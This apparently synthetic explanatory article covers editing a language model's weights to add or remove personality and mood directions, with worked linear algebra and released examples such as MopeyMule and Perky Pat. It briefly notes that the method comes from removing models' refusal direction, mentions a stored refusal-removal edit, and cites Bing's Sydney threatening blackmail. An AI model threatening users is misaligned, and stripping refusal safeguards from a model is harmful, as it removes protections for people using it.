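# Adding and removing personality and mood traits by editing a language model's weights without training

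## Traits, directions and weights: the background

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train the models behind chatbots to reply in the voice of an assistant, which tends to have a recognisable manner that is polite, upbeat, careful and sometimes flattering. This manner can change. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and produced declarations of love and threats of blackmail. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) cites this as a dramatic example of a model's "personality" changing without warning.

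Developers who want to change a model's personality or mood usually train it further. Editing the model's weights (its stored numbers) directly requires no training and takes less computation. Researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with a trait such as gloominess or agreeableness, then change some of the weights so that the pattern is always present or always absent. The change persists in every later conversation.

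### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model's weights are the numbers it stores, usually billions of them. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and every question. Activations are the numbers the model computes by running a particular text through the weights, and it computes new ones for each token. A single gloomy reply results from the activations for that text, but a lasting tendency to reply gloomily has to come from the weights or from something that recurs in the texts the model is given.

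Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers from the bottom of the stack to the top. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

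Each layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Both multiply the stream by a weight matrix (the "read"), compute something, multiply the result by another weight matrix and add it back to the stream (the "write"). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

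$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream halfway through that layer, once attention has added its part. Follow this down to the bottom of the stack and the stream at any layer turns out to be a plain sum: the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

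Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, that information persists unless a later layer deletes it, for instance by writing its negative. Every write goes through a fixed linear map. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) bases its account of how components communicate on this fact. Editing the output matrices can therefore control which patterns the layers are able to write.

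### What it means for a trait to be a direction

The residual stream can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. No axis of that space is special, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect a single entry to represent gloominess, which may instead lie along a direction, a fixed mixture of many entries. A trait direction is a direction in the residual stream along which a personality trait, mood or persona varies. The projection of an activation onto it (how far the point lies along that direction) roughly measures how much of the trait is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of furriness, where a large projection onto the furriness direction means that the model represents its input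 as strongly involving fur.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions, and whether they do is an open research question. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form is that some features are directions, and the survey includes a study that found linear directions for pessimism and sycophancy (insincere flattery) in two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. Lee and colleagues also argue that a claim that a feature is a direction has a definite meaning only for a specific model, location in that model, definition of the feature and dataset. "The gloominess direction" is therefore shorthand for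 the direction found using one set of texts at one layer of one model.

The usual way to find a trait direction is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activations without the trait from the average activations with it. In an invented example with a residual stream of only three entries, two gloomy replies give the activations (5, 5, 1) and (3, 7, 3), and two ordinary replies give (2, 1, 3) and (0, 3, 1). The gloomy average is (4, 6, 2) and the ordinary average is (1, 2, 2), so the difference is (3, 4, 0). The third entry is zero because it varied from reply to reply for reasons unrelated to gloom, and averaging cancelled that variation.

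The difference has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. Dividing by that length gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose a new reply has the activation (2, 6, 5). Its projection onto this direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.0. This is closer to the gloomy average's 7.2 than to the ordinary average's 2.2, so the new reply leans gloomy.

Activation steering adds a multiple of the same trait direction to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. For example, adding half the difference to the ordinary average moves it from (1, 2, 2) to (2.5, 4, 2), whose projection is 4.7, midway between ordinary and gloomy.

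Averaging cancels only what is unrelated to the trait. If the gloomy replies all happened to be short, the vector would include shortness too. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had this problem when they extracted emotion vectors, directions for concepts such as fear or joy, from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They identified the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text and removed them from the vectors, but still expected some confounds to remain.

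A wide gap between the two averages doesn't guarantee that steering will work either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the size of the gap with the success of steering across 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship. The only way to learn whether a direction controls a trait is to intervene on it and read what the model then writes.

### Four ways to change a model's manner

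The easiest way to change a model's traits is a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation ("answer as a burnt-out office worker"). It needs no access to the model's internals, but it works only while the text is there. Lambert's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, which ranks methods by effect and effort, describes prompting as surprisingly effective but not stable.

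Activation steering needs access to the model's internals and a small addition on every forward pass. Turning it off restores the original model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes it as needing little compute but usually transient, and sensitive to the wording of prompts. It can also reduce a model's abilities. When Anthropic steered against unwanted traits that models had picked up in training, the traits weakened, but scores on a general knowledge test also fell.

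A weight edit builds the intervention into the model's stored weights. It requires access to those weights, which in practice means an open model, and it has to be made only once. The edited model runs at its normal speed, and anyone who downloads it gets the changed character. However, the edit's strength can no longer be reduced while the model runs, and any confound in the direction becomes permanent too. The best-known edit of this kind is weight orthogonalization, which changes the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they can no longer write along a chosen direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, while studying how chat models decline requests.

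Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired manner, is the most resource-intensive method because it takes data and a good deal of computation. It spreads the change over many weights rather than along a single identifiable direction. Its effects also seem to be the hardest to dislodge. Lambert describes a test in which researchers prompted models to break character. Characters set by system prompts broke easily, steering was inconsistent from model to model, and fine-tuned character persisted. The test did not include direct weight edits. These might be as permanent as fine-tuning but as uneven as steering, since they use the same directions as steering, but that is an untested guess.

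### Traits, moods and personas

A trait is a lasting disposition. An agreeable person, for example, is agreeable on most days and with most people. A mood or an emotion is a temporary state that changes with circumstances. A persona is a cluster of traits that makes up a character, such as a gruff detective or the helpful assistant that chatbots are trained to play. The field does not always use these terms this way. Anthropic uses "persona vector" to mean a direction for a single trait, such as sycophancy, rather than a whole character. An automated procedure extracts this direction from a description of the trait.

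Moods in language models differ from moods in the everyday sense. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are mostly local, meaning they represent whatever emotion is relevant to the current text. While the model writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to tracking the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that persistent neural activity holds an emotional state, although the model can still keep track of one by attending to earlier tokens. The same vectors represent the emotions of whoever is speaking, and a separate, nearly perpendicular set represents the emotions of the other party.

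Permanently writing a "gloomy" direction into a model's weights turns a mood into a trait, because the gloom no longer depends on context. By the same reasoning, removing the direction might make the gloomy characters in the model's fiction less gloomy, along with the assistant. Ordinary training also shifts the average level of a mood, which is already something like a trait. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the later stages of training raised the activation of "broody" and "gloomy" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and lowered that of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated".

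### Measuring a trait

Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate how well short statements describe them, and the ratings add up to a score for each trait. Many researchers have given the same kind of questionnaire to language models. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire to 12 open models and reported that their answers did not reliably match their behaviour.

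The scales may be part of the problem. Even in people, Big Five scores predict specific behaviour only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites work in which models' answers to HEXACO, another inventory designed for humans, often did not reproduce the inventory's own structure. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on 11 models. They compared Big Five items with questions about the exact behaviour under test, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards cautiously in a particular gambling game. Within one conversation, the specific questions correlated with behaviour at about 0.40 on the three tasks that involve deliberate choice, while the best Big Five scales correlated at 0.06 to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the questions and the task were in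 separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy, which suggests that the model had partly been acting on its own earlier answers.

Better scales do not make self-report accurate in general. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding unwanted disclaimers, and compared the models' answers with ratings of their open-ended replies. Self-report correlated with human ratings at 0.09 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below the average model on guardedness in its self-report, but human raters put it slightly above average. An edit that raises a model's neuroticism score may therefore have changed only its self-report.

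The main alternative is a language-model judge, a second model that reads the replies and scores them for the trait. Judges are cheap, and in Contreras's data they agreed moderately with people (0.51), but they have their own biases. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters, and on the responsiveness scale they agreed with the models' self-descriptions much more than people did. An edit that makes replies longer could therefore change a judge's score on some traits without changing the trait itself.

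Every measure needs a comparison, because any large enough change to the residual stream disturbs a model, and a disturbed model may well seem listless or rude. A random-direction control applies the same intervention with a random direction of equal size. Any effect of the trait direction beyond that can count as specific. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) repeats its experiment with five random draws, keeping each random vector the same length as the steering vector and fixed across all the test questions. The steering vectors clearly beat the random ones with the original answer format, but the average effect was zero when the answers were reversed. So a direction can pass the random control and still be tied more to the form of an answer than to its meaning.

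Deleting a random direction is a weaker control for trait removal than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost anything of interest, so deleting it has almost no effect. Deleting a trait direction can have a larger effect simply because the model uses that direction. Deleting the direction of an unrelated trait would be a harder and fairer test.

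### How deep does character go?

If character is shallow, meaning that a trait depends on a single direction, then that direction should be enough both to install the trait and to remove it. For example, adding the direction for gloominess should make a model gloomy across all sorts of topics, and deleting it from a gloomy model should end the gloom. Both edits should barely affect the model's other abilities, and the same edits with a random direction should neither add nor remove the gloom.

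If character is instead deep, many components carry a trait in different forms, or the trait depends on components that the model also uses for other things. Trying to remove the trait should then either fail, because other components still produce it, or damage much of the model's other behavior.

Adding a trait is the easier half of the test, since it requires only that later layers respond to the added direction. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers a behaviour may not be its only or complete representation, and that transformers can hold the same information redundantly in many places. Adding a trait successfully therefore doesn't show whether the trait depends on that direction alone or is also represented elsewhere. Removing the direction can distinguish these cases only if the model had the trait to begin with (deleting malice from a polite model proves little) and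 the direction was extracted well, because a trait would also survive the removal of a poorly extracted direction. The strongest evidence that a trait is deep would be that one direction reliably switches it on, yet the trait survives when that direction is removed.

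## The mathematics of removing and adding a direction

Removing a direction from a model's weights takes one line of linear algebra, and the guarantee that comes with it has a short proof. Flipping the sign in that line makes a trait more extreme at both ends instead of pushing the model towards one of them, so adding a trait takes a different kind of edit.

### Removing a direction from one matrix

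Start with a single output matrix $W$. It turns a layer's internal result $x$ into the vector $Wx$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Let $r$ be a trait direction of length 1, and write $r^\top v$ for the projection of a vector $v$ onto it. The part of the write that lies along $r$ has size $r^\top W x$. To remove it, subtract that much of $r$:

$$Wx - r\,(r^\top W x) = (W - r r^\top W)\,x$$

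The right-hand side is just another matrix multiplying $x$, so nobody has to do the subtraction while the model runs. It is enough to replace $W$ once with

$$W' = W - r r^\top W$$

Because $r$ has length 1, $r^\top r = 1$, so $r^\top W' = r^\top W - (r^\top r)\,r^\top W = 0$. The edited matrix's output therefore has no component along $r$ for any input.

For a worked example, shrink the stream to two entries and take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which passes its input straight through, and let the input be (1, 2). Before the edit, the component along $r$ is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The edited matrix is

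$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its output is (−0.32, 0.24), whose component along $r$ is −0.192 + 0.192 = 0. The part of the output at right angles to $r$, along (0.8, −0.6), is −0.4 both before and after.

The vector $r$ must be rescaled to length 1. Using the raw difference of means, say (3, 4) with length 5, would multiply the component by 1 − 25 = −24 and turn 2.2 into −52.8. The sign of $r$ makes no difference, because two minus signs cancel in $rr^\top$. So if gloom and cheer are opposite ends of one direction, removing gloom and removing cheer are the same edit.

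A component of zero does not necessarily mean "neutral" either. In the three-entry example of the previous section, ordinary replies averaged 2.2 along the gloomy direction and gloomy ones averaged 7.2. Removal sets both to 0, which is further from gloom than the ordinary replies were. We can learn how this affects the model's manner only by examining the later layers and the text they produce.

### Which matrices to edit, and the link to ablation

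The edit has to cover every matrix that writes to the residual stream, since every layer adds to it. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky, 2024) lists these as the embedding matrix (which holds each token's starting vector), the positional embedding matrix in models that have one, and the attention and MLP output matrices of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative MLPs per layer, each with its own output matrix to edit. The matrices that read from the stream stay unchanged.

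Editing all of these gives exactly the same model as directional ablation, if the ablation deletes the component along $r$ after every write and at every token. To prove it, write $P = I - rr^\top$ for the operation of removing that component. Applying $P$ twice is the same as applying it once, because the second time there is nothing left to remove. Number the writes from the bottom of the stack upwards, counting attention and MLP separately, and let $f_n(h)$ be what write $n$ adds when the stream is $h$. The last step inside $f_n$ is multiplication by an output matrix, so editing that matrix turns $f_n$ into $Pf_n$. With $e$ for the token's original starting vector, the ablated model computes

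$$h_0 = Pe, \qquad h_n = P\big(h_{n-1} + f_n(h_{n-1})\big)$$

and the edited model computes

$$h'_0 = Pe, \qquad h'_n = h'_{n-1} + P f_n(h'_{n-1})$$

The two streams start out equal, with no component along $r$. Suppose this is still true after $n-1$ writes. Then $Ph_{n-1} = h_{n-1}$, and the ablated model's formula expands to $h_{n-1} + Pf_n(h_{n-1})$, which is the edited model's formula. The new stream also has no component along $r$, so by induction the two streams are equal after every write. Attention also reads other tokens' streams, but those match too. The argument doesn't require the layers to be linear.

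So a result from full directional ablation of a running model also applies to edited weights without a new experiment, apart from small rounding errors, but this isn't true of a result from ablating at one layer.

### Where the guarantee fails

The weight edit stops a matrix from writing along $r$ but doesn't remove what is already there. If one matrix stays unedited, whatever it writes along $r$ remains in the stream through the last layer. The edited layers above can't cancel it, because they would have to write along $-r$, which the edit also prevents. In the worked example, an unedited layer that adds (1, 0) contributes a component of 0.6 along $r$, which reaches the top of the stack unchanged.

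A common recommendation is to leave some matrices unedited. The developer FailSpy (2024), in *abliterator.py*, a small code library for removing directions from open models, recommends skipping the first and last couple of layers because edits there can change the output dramatically. This may well be sensible engineering, but the proof no longer applies to the resulting model.

Editing $W$ alone also misses bias terms. Some models add a fixed vector $b$ after the matrix multiplication, so the output is $Wx + b$, and the component $r^\top b$ remains for every input. With $b$ = (0.5, 0.5), that component is 0.7. Subtracting $r\,(r^\top b)$ from $b$ removes it.

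The guarantee holds only if every matrix avoids the same set of directions. Difference of means gives a slightly different direction at each layer, so an easy mistake is to edit each layer with its own. Suppose one layer has (0.6, 0.8) removed and the next has (1, 0) removed. The second layer then turns the input (1, 2) into (0, 2), which has a component of 1.6 along the direction removed from the first layer. Per-layer ablation of a running model would behave differently, because each ablation also removes its direction from what lower layers wrote.

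Rescaling steps can also break the proof. Most transformers normalise the stream only when a layer reads it, which doesn't affect the proof. Some, including Google's Gemma 2, also normalise each layer's output and multiply it entry by entry by learned gains $\gamma$ before adding it to the stream. The gains can make a vector that was perpendicular to $r$ no longer perpendicular. In such a model, the edit must remove the direction with entries $\gamma_i r_i$ (rescaled to length 1) from the matrix's output, so that the vector added to the stream has no component along $r$.

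Even the harmless kind of normalising slightly enlarges what remains after a direction is removed. Removal leaves everything perpendicular to $r$ unchanged in the stream but shortens the stream vector, and the next layer rescales its input to a standard size. If the trait component made up 1% of the squared length, the rest grows by about 0.5%.

### Adding a trait is a different operation

The obvious way to strengthen a trait is to put back more of the component:

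$$W_k = W + k\,r r^\top W$$

This multiplies the component along $r$ by $1 + k$. Removal is the case $k = -1$, and $k = 1$ doubles the component. For the input (1, 2), doubling takes the component from 2.2 to 4.4, as intended. For (−1, −2), it takes the component from −2.2 to −4.4, further from the trait. An input with no component along $r$, such as (0.8, −0.6), does not change. Amplification therefore exaggerates whatever the layer already writes along $r$, so gloomy passages become gloomier and cheerful ones more cheerful.

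It can still shift a model's average manner when the ordinary level is not zero. In the earlier example, doubling would move the average for ordinary replies from 2.2 to 4.4, about halfway to the gloomy replies' average of 7.2. If ordinary replies had averaged −2.2, the same edit would have made the model less gloomy. Whether the edit strengthens or weakens the trait depends on whether the model's ordinary average is above or below zero, which can't be determined from the trait direction alone.

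Reliably moving inputs towards the trait requires an offset, which adds the same amount of $r$ to every input. Adding $2.2\,r$ raises the component along $r$ from 2.2 to 4.4 for (1, 2) and from −2.2 to 0 for (−1, −2), so both move towards the trait. A bias term can supply this offset. Adding $c\,r$ to the bias on one layer's output is identical to activation steering at that layer with strength $c$ at every token, so evidence from such steering would carry over exactly to a model with the bias built in.

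Many current models, including Llama 3, have no bias terms on these outputs, and changing the matrix cannot have the same effect as adding one. The change $\Delta$ would have to satisfy $\Delta x = c\,r$ for every input $x$. But $\Delta(-x) = -\Delta x$ for any matrix, so a change that pushes the output towards the trait for one input pushes it away by the same amount for the opposite input.

There are partial ways round this. Real inputs to an output matrix don't fill the space evenly, and if their average $m$ is not zero, the edit

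$$\Delta = c\,\frac{r\,m^\top}{m^\top m}$$

gives a push of $c$ on average. Inputs that resemble $m$ get more and inputs opposed to it get a push in the wrong direction. Suppose the inputs are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), with average (0, 2). Both then receive exactly $c$, while a stray (−1, −2) receives $-c$. How closely this imitates steering depends on how steady that shared component is, which someone would have to measure for each matrix.

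The embedding matrix is a special case because each token looks up exactly one starting vector. Adding $c\,r$ to every starting vector therefore gives every token the same push, without a bias term. However, this push is added before the first layer, where the residual stream usually has a much smaller norm than in the middle layers, so a push large enough to matter at a middle layer could overwhelm the original signal in the first few layers.

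### The induction formula of Allbert and colleagues

Allbert and colleagues adapted weight orthogonalization to trait induction, working with an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B and a list of 179 traits. For each trait they took the difference of means at layer 18 between replies under a system prompt that demanded the trait and neutral replies, using 1,500 prompts. Their formula changes an activation $a$ to

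$$a' = a - (a \cdot r)\,r + \alpha\,\bar t\,r$$

where $\bar t$ is the average projection of the trait activations onto $r$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

They describe amplifying a trait as projecting the activation onto the trait direction and adding the projection back. Their formula instead replaces the existing component with the trait average times $\alpha$. With a unit direction, $a' \cdot r = \alpha\bar t$ for every activation. For example, with $\bar t$ = 7.2 from the gloomy replies and $\alpha$ = 1.3, the inputs (1, 2) and (−1, −2) start at 2.2 and −2.2, and both end at 9.36.

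This avoids the wrong-way push of amplification, but it also erases all variation along the direction. Sentences about a funeral and a birthday would have the same level of gloom at that layer, whereas steering by a constant amount would keep the difference between them. Allbert and colleagues found that values of $\alpha$ between 1.3 and 1.4 worked, while higher values produced garbled text and lower ones changed little. The range may be this narrow partly because holding every token above the average level of replies written to display the trait puts the model in an unusual state.

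The scale of $\alpha$ is also awkward, because it multiplies the distance from zero, not from neutral. If neutral replies averaged −6 and trait replies −1, raising $\alpha$ above 1 would move the activation back towards neutral. The same $\alpha$ can therefore push strongly towards one trait but weakly towards another, or even away from it.

The formula also requires $r$ to have length 1, but Allbert and colleagues define it as the raw difference of means and do not mention rescaling it. For a direction of length $L$, the formula multiplies the old component by $1 - L^2$ and the substitute by $L^2$. With $L = 5$, the input that should have ended at 9.36 ends at 181.2. The values of $\alpha$ that worked were just above 1, which would make more sense if $r$ were a unit vector, so their code may have rescaled it.

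They call this part of their method "Feature Induction via Weight Orthogonalization", but the formula applies to activations. The removal edit could build the first two terms into the weights, but the last term is a constant, and Llama 3's output matrices have no bias to hold it. FailSpy's library doesn't supply this step either. Its documentation covers only removal and mentions adding features as a hope for later versions, so it is unclear how induction gets into the weights. A released model with an installed mood might contain amplification, an edit that gives the right shift only on average, or added bias terms. These would behave differently on text whose activations along the direction start with the opposite sign to the intended mood.

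### Several directions at once

A trait may occupy more than one direction, or an editor may want to remove several traits together. Put $k$ directions that are mutually perpendicular and of length 1 side by side as the columns of a matrix $R$. The edit becomes

$$W' = W - R R^\top W$$

The equivalence proof goes through unchanged with $P = I - RR^\top$.

Trait directions usually overlap, so they need to be made perpendicular before they are removed. Otherwise, removing one direction can bring back part of another that was already removed. For example, taking $r$ = (0.6, 0.8) out of (1, 2) leaves (−0.32, 0.24). Taking out (1, 0) next leaves (0, 0.24), which has a component of 0.192 along $r$. To avoid this, we replace (1, 0) with the part of it perpendicular to $r$, which is (0.8, −0.6) after rescaling. Removing both directions then leaves nothing in this example, because it has only two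 dimensions. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a few directions are a small share of the space, though not necessarily a small share of what the model uses.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, instead used the same kind of projection to clean a trait direction before using it. They extracted a pain direction from 25 open models by contrasting painful sentences with controls. They then projected out the main patterns of variation among the control sentences, enough to account for half the variance. This changed the vector they later used for steering but didn't change the models' weights.

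### LEACE and the least disruptive removal

The simple projection treats all directions in the stream alike, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and many entries vary together. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives the best removal that accounts for these correlations. It first proves that if two groups of activations have the same average, no linear classifier can tell them apart better than a constant guess, and that the converse also holds. Erasing a trait in this linear sense therefore means making the averages equal. Many projections do that, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average.

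For a trait that is simply present or absent, let $\delta$ be the difference between the group averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. When $\Sigma$ is invertible, their formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

LEACE still subtracts along the difference of means, but a second direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, sets the amount. Suppose $\delta$ = (0.6, 0.8), the overall average is zero, the two entries have variances 1 and 0.8, and their covariance is 0.6. Then $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ = (0, 1), so the amount depends only on the second entry. The input (1, 2) becomes (−0.5, 0), where plain projection gave (−0.32, 0.24). This input moves further under LEACE, but the average squared change over all inputs is smaller, at 1.25 compared with 1.45 for plain projection.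 The LEACE output has a component of −0.3 along $\delta$ rather than 0, because LEACE equalises the group averages without zeroing that component for every token.

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to plain projection when activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. LEACE removes more directions when there are more than two groups, but still relatively few. Belrose and colleagues erased an 18-way part-of-speech label from the language model BERT by removing 17 dimensions, whereas an older iterative method removed 360 without fully erasing the label.

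The choice of offset $\mu$ matters when removing a trait from a model's character. LEACE moves the groups with and without the trait to their overall average. If it were fitted to equal numbers of gloomy and ordinary replies, with averages of 7.2 and 2.2 along the trait direction, both averages would become 4.7. The model would then be equally gloomy everywhere, and gloomier than before on ordinary text. An editor could instead set both to the ordinary level of 2.2, since any constant hides the trait from a linear classifier equally well. Either choice requires a bias term.

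Moving LEACE into weights also runs into the different-direction problem, because averages and covariances differ from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues handled this by applying a separate eraser before each layer while the model ran. They fitted the erasers from the bottom up, since each one changes all the activations above it, and erasers fitted separately to the unedited model may fail when used together. Weight orthogonalization with a direction from the unedited model can fail for the same reason. Once the lower layers have changed, the two groups may differ at higher layers along a new direction perpendicular to $r$, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

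### What the algebra cannot settle

The formulas work for any vector, so they can't show that $r$ represents the trait. Tagliabue and colleagues tested their cleaned pain direction on sentences that describe an injury but state that no pain is felt. These sentences scored well below painful ones in every model but above all the other controls, so the direction still carried some information about injury, which an edit to remove pain would also remove.

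Equal averages also don't fully hide the difference between two groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank one group above the other. If nine gloomy replies score −1 and one scores 9, their average is 0. Ten ordinary replies that all score 0 have the same average, yet a random ordinary reply scores higher than a random gloomy one nine times in ten. A model's layers are also nonlinear, so they may detect differences that a linear classifier misses. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear method, without severely damaging the activations, is generally intractable.

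The algebra also doesn't show whether later layers need the direction for something else. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, give a small example from networks that compress and reconstruct colours. They trained a network to represent red along a known dimension and then zeroed that dimension's weights. The network lost red, but also cyan, which is opposite red on the colour wheel. Projecting red out of the running activations had left cyan intact. The two interventions are not equivalent here because the network rescales its activations between them. Zeroing the weights removed red alone only in a network trained to keep everything else out of that dimension, and chatbots are not trained with a dimension reserved for a trait such as gloom.

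Belrose and colleagues measured how much removal can harm a language model's predictions by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser, which ignores correlations and has no offset, raised the error to 3.24. Both erasers removed the same linear information, so the extra damage came from the method. Using only the cruder eraser would have led to an overestimate of how much the model depends on parts of speech. Simply projecting out a trait direction carries the same risk because it also ignores correlations.

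## Released models with an installed mood or personality

In May 2024 FailSpy, who developed the direction-removal library mentioned earlier, released Llama-3-8B-Instruct-MopeyMule, a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model that is gloomy in every conversation. Other developers soon copied the method or reversed it. The developers of these models published sample conversations and impressions but almost no measurements, so the models are best treated as case reports.

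### MopeyMule and the "prompt" in the weights

People had been asking FailSpy whether weight orthogonalization could take away a model's relentless positivity, or work in reverse. To find out, FailSpy ran 1,024 harmless requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, through Llama 3 twice, once with no system prompt and once with a system prompt that asked for grumpy, irritable replies. FailSpy used the difference in activations to get a direction, then amplified that direction in the weights.

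The published conversations have no system prompt and use a temperature of 0.01, which makes the model choose its most likely next token almost every time, so the gloom isn't a result of random sampling. In one conversation, a user asks for some facts about the moon and gets only one, that it is a big rock that goes around the Earth. When the user asks how it got there, MopeyMule replies that it doesn't know and adds, "I'm just a big rock too".

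Another user wants to liven up a niece's birthday party. MopeyMule's reply includes a sigh, questions the point, and suggests balloons or maybe some cake, then a present if the user is feeling really adventurous. When the user proposes a superhero theme, the model's grudging reply suggests a cape and some masks but warns that the niece will lose or stain the cape.

FailSpy describes the edit as putting a "prompt" into the weights, so that the model always behaves roughly as it did under the grumpy system prompt. The opposite edit would act as a negative prompt that steers the model away from that behavior. This comparison is useful but limited, because a system prompt can affect different questions differently, whereas a difference of means keeps only the average effect over all 1,024 requests. A manner should survive this averaging, since a grumpy reply about the moon has a lot in common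 with a grumpy reply about a party, but an instruction whose effect depends on the question should mostly disappear.

The developer anakin87 used the MopeyMule recipe to make *yo-Llama-3-8B-Instruct*, a model that raps. The recipe, run with a system prompt that told Llama 3 to act like a rapper, gave one candidate direction for each layer. anakin87 applied the candidates one at a time, read some of the results and kept the direction that worked best. The model introduces itself in rhyming couplets. anakin87 also tried a prompt for an assistant that gives right answers while nonchalantly persuading the user to visit Italy, but found no single direction that reproduced this behavior. Some directions made the model mention Italy occasionally, and one made it digress.

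The recipe installs a verse form in the rap model as readily as it installs melancholy in MopeyMule, so its success with MopeyMule doesn't show that Llama 3 has anything like a mood to adjust.

### Perky Pat, the same edit in reverse

The developer grimjim, in *Llama-3-Perky-Pat-Instruct-8B* (2024), made the opposite model by simple subtraction. If $W$ is a matrix from the original Llama 3 and $W_M$ is MopeyMule's version of it, then Perky Pat's version is

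$$W_P = W - (W_M - W) = 2W - W_M$$

The result, according to grimjim, is more enthusiastic and longer replies, along with "some unhealed damage".

Whether we can conclude that gloom and cheer are two ends of one direction depends on exactly how FailSpy edited the weights. If the edit simply multiplied the component along the gloomy direction by $1+k$, then Perky Pat multiplies it by $1-k$. With $k = 1$, a component of 2.2 in Llama 3 becomes 4.4 in MopeyMule and 0 in Perky Pat, so Perky Pat is Llama 3 with the direction removed. With $k = 3$, the component becomes 8.8 in MopeyMule and −4.4 in Perky Pat, so Perky Pat reverses its sign. Either edit could produce a livelier model.

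Perky Pat is useful as an accidental control for MopeyMule, because its weights differ from the original model's by the same amount but with the opposite sign. If MopeyMule's short, dull answers came only from a general disturbance to the weights, Perky Pat's answers should also be short and dull. They were apparently long and lively, so the sign of the edit matters as well as its size. This evidence is one developer's impression of a chat, but nobody published a better control for MopeyMule. The comparison also suggests that the direction mixes mood with length, since replies got shorter as they got gloomier and longer as they got livelier.

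grimjim proposed storing such differences as reusable add-ons, under the name Orthogonalized Vector Adaptation, and applying them to other models fine-tuned from Llama 3 Instruct. The result would work like a LoRA adapter that required no training. It could also be tiny. The change $r r^\top W$ is just the column $r$ multiplied by the single row $r^\top W$, so for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, 8,192 numbers are enough to store a change to almost 17 million.

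A stored removal edit is no longer guaranteed to remove the direction completely once a model has been fine-tuned, because the stored row comes from the original model's $W$. If fine-tuning has turned $W$ into $V$, applying the edit gives $V - r r^\top W$, whose output still has a component $r^\top (V - W)x$ along $r$. The edit therefore misses whatever fine-tuning changed along that direction. Stored edits can fail even without this mismatch. When grimjim merged a stored refusal edit into the original Llama 3 Instruct, the edit worked at about half strength, but at full strength the model produced incoherent text.

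### 179 traits in one model

Allbert and colleagues used nearly the same method for their 179 traits, which they compiled from established personality models and everyday adjectives. They demonstrated it with a chat interface where a user could pick one trait, or blend several and set the strength of each. That sounds more like changing the activations of a running model than saving an edited one, so it is safer to count their results as steering.

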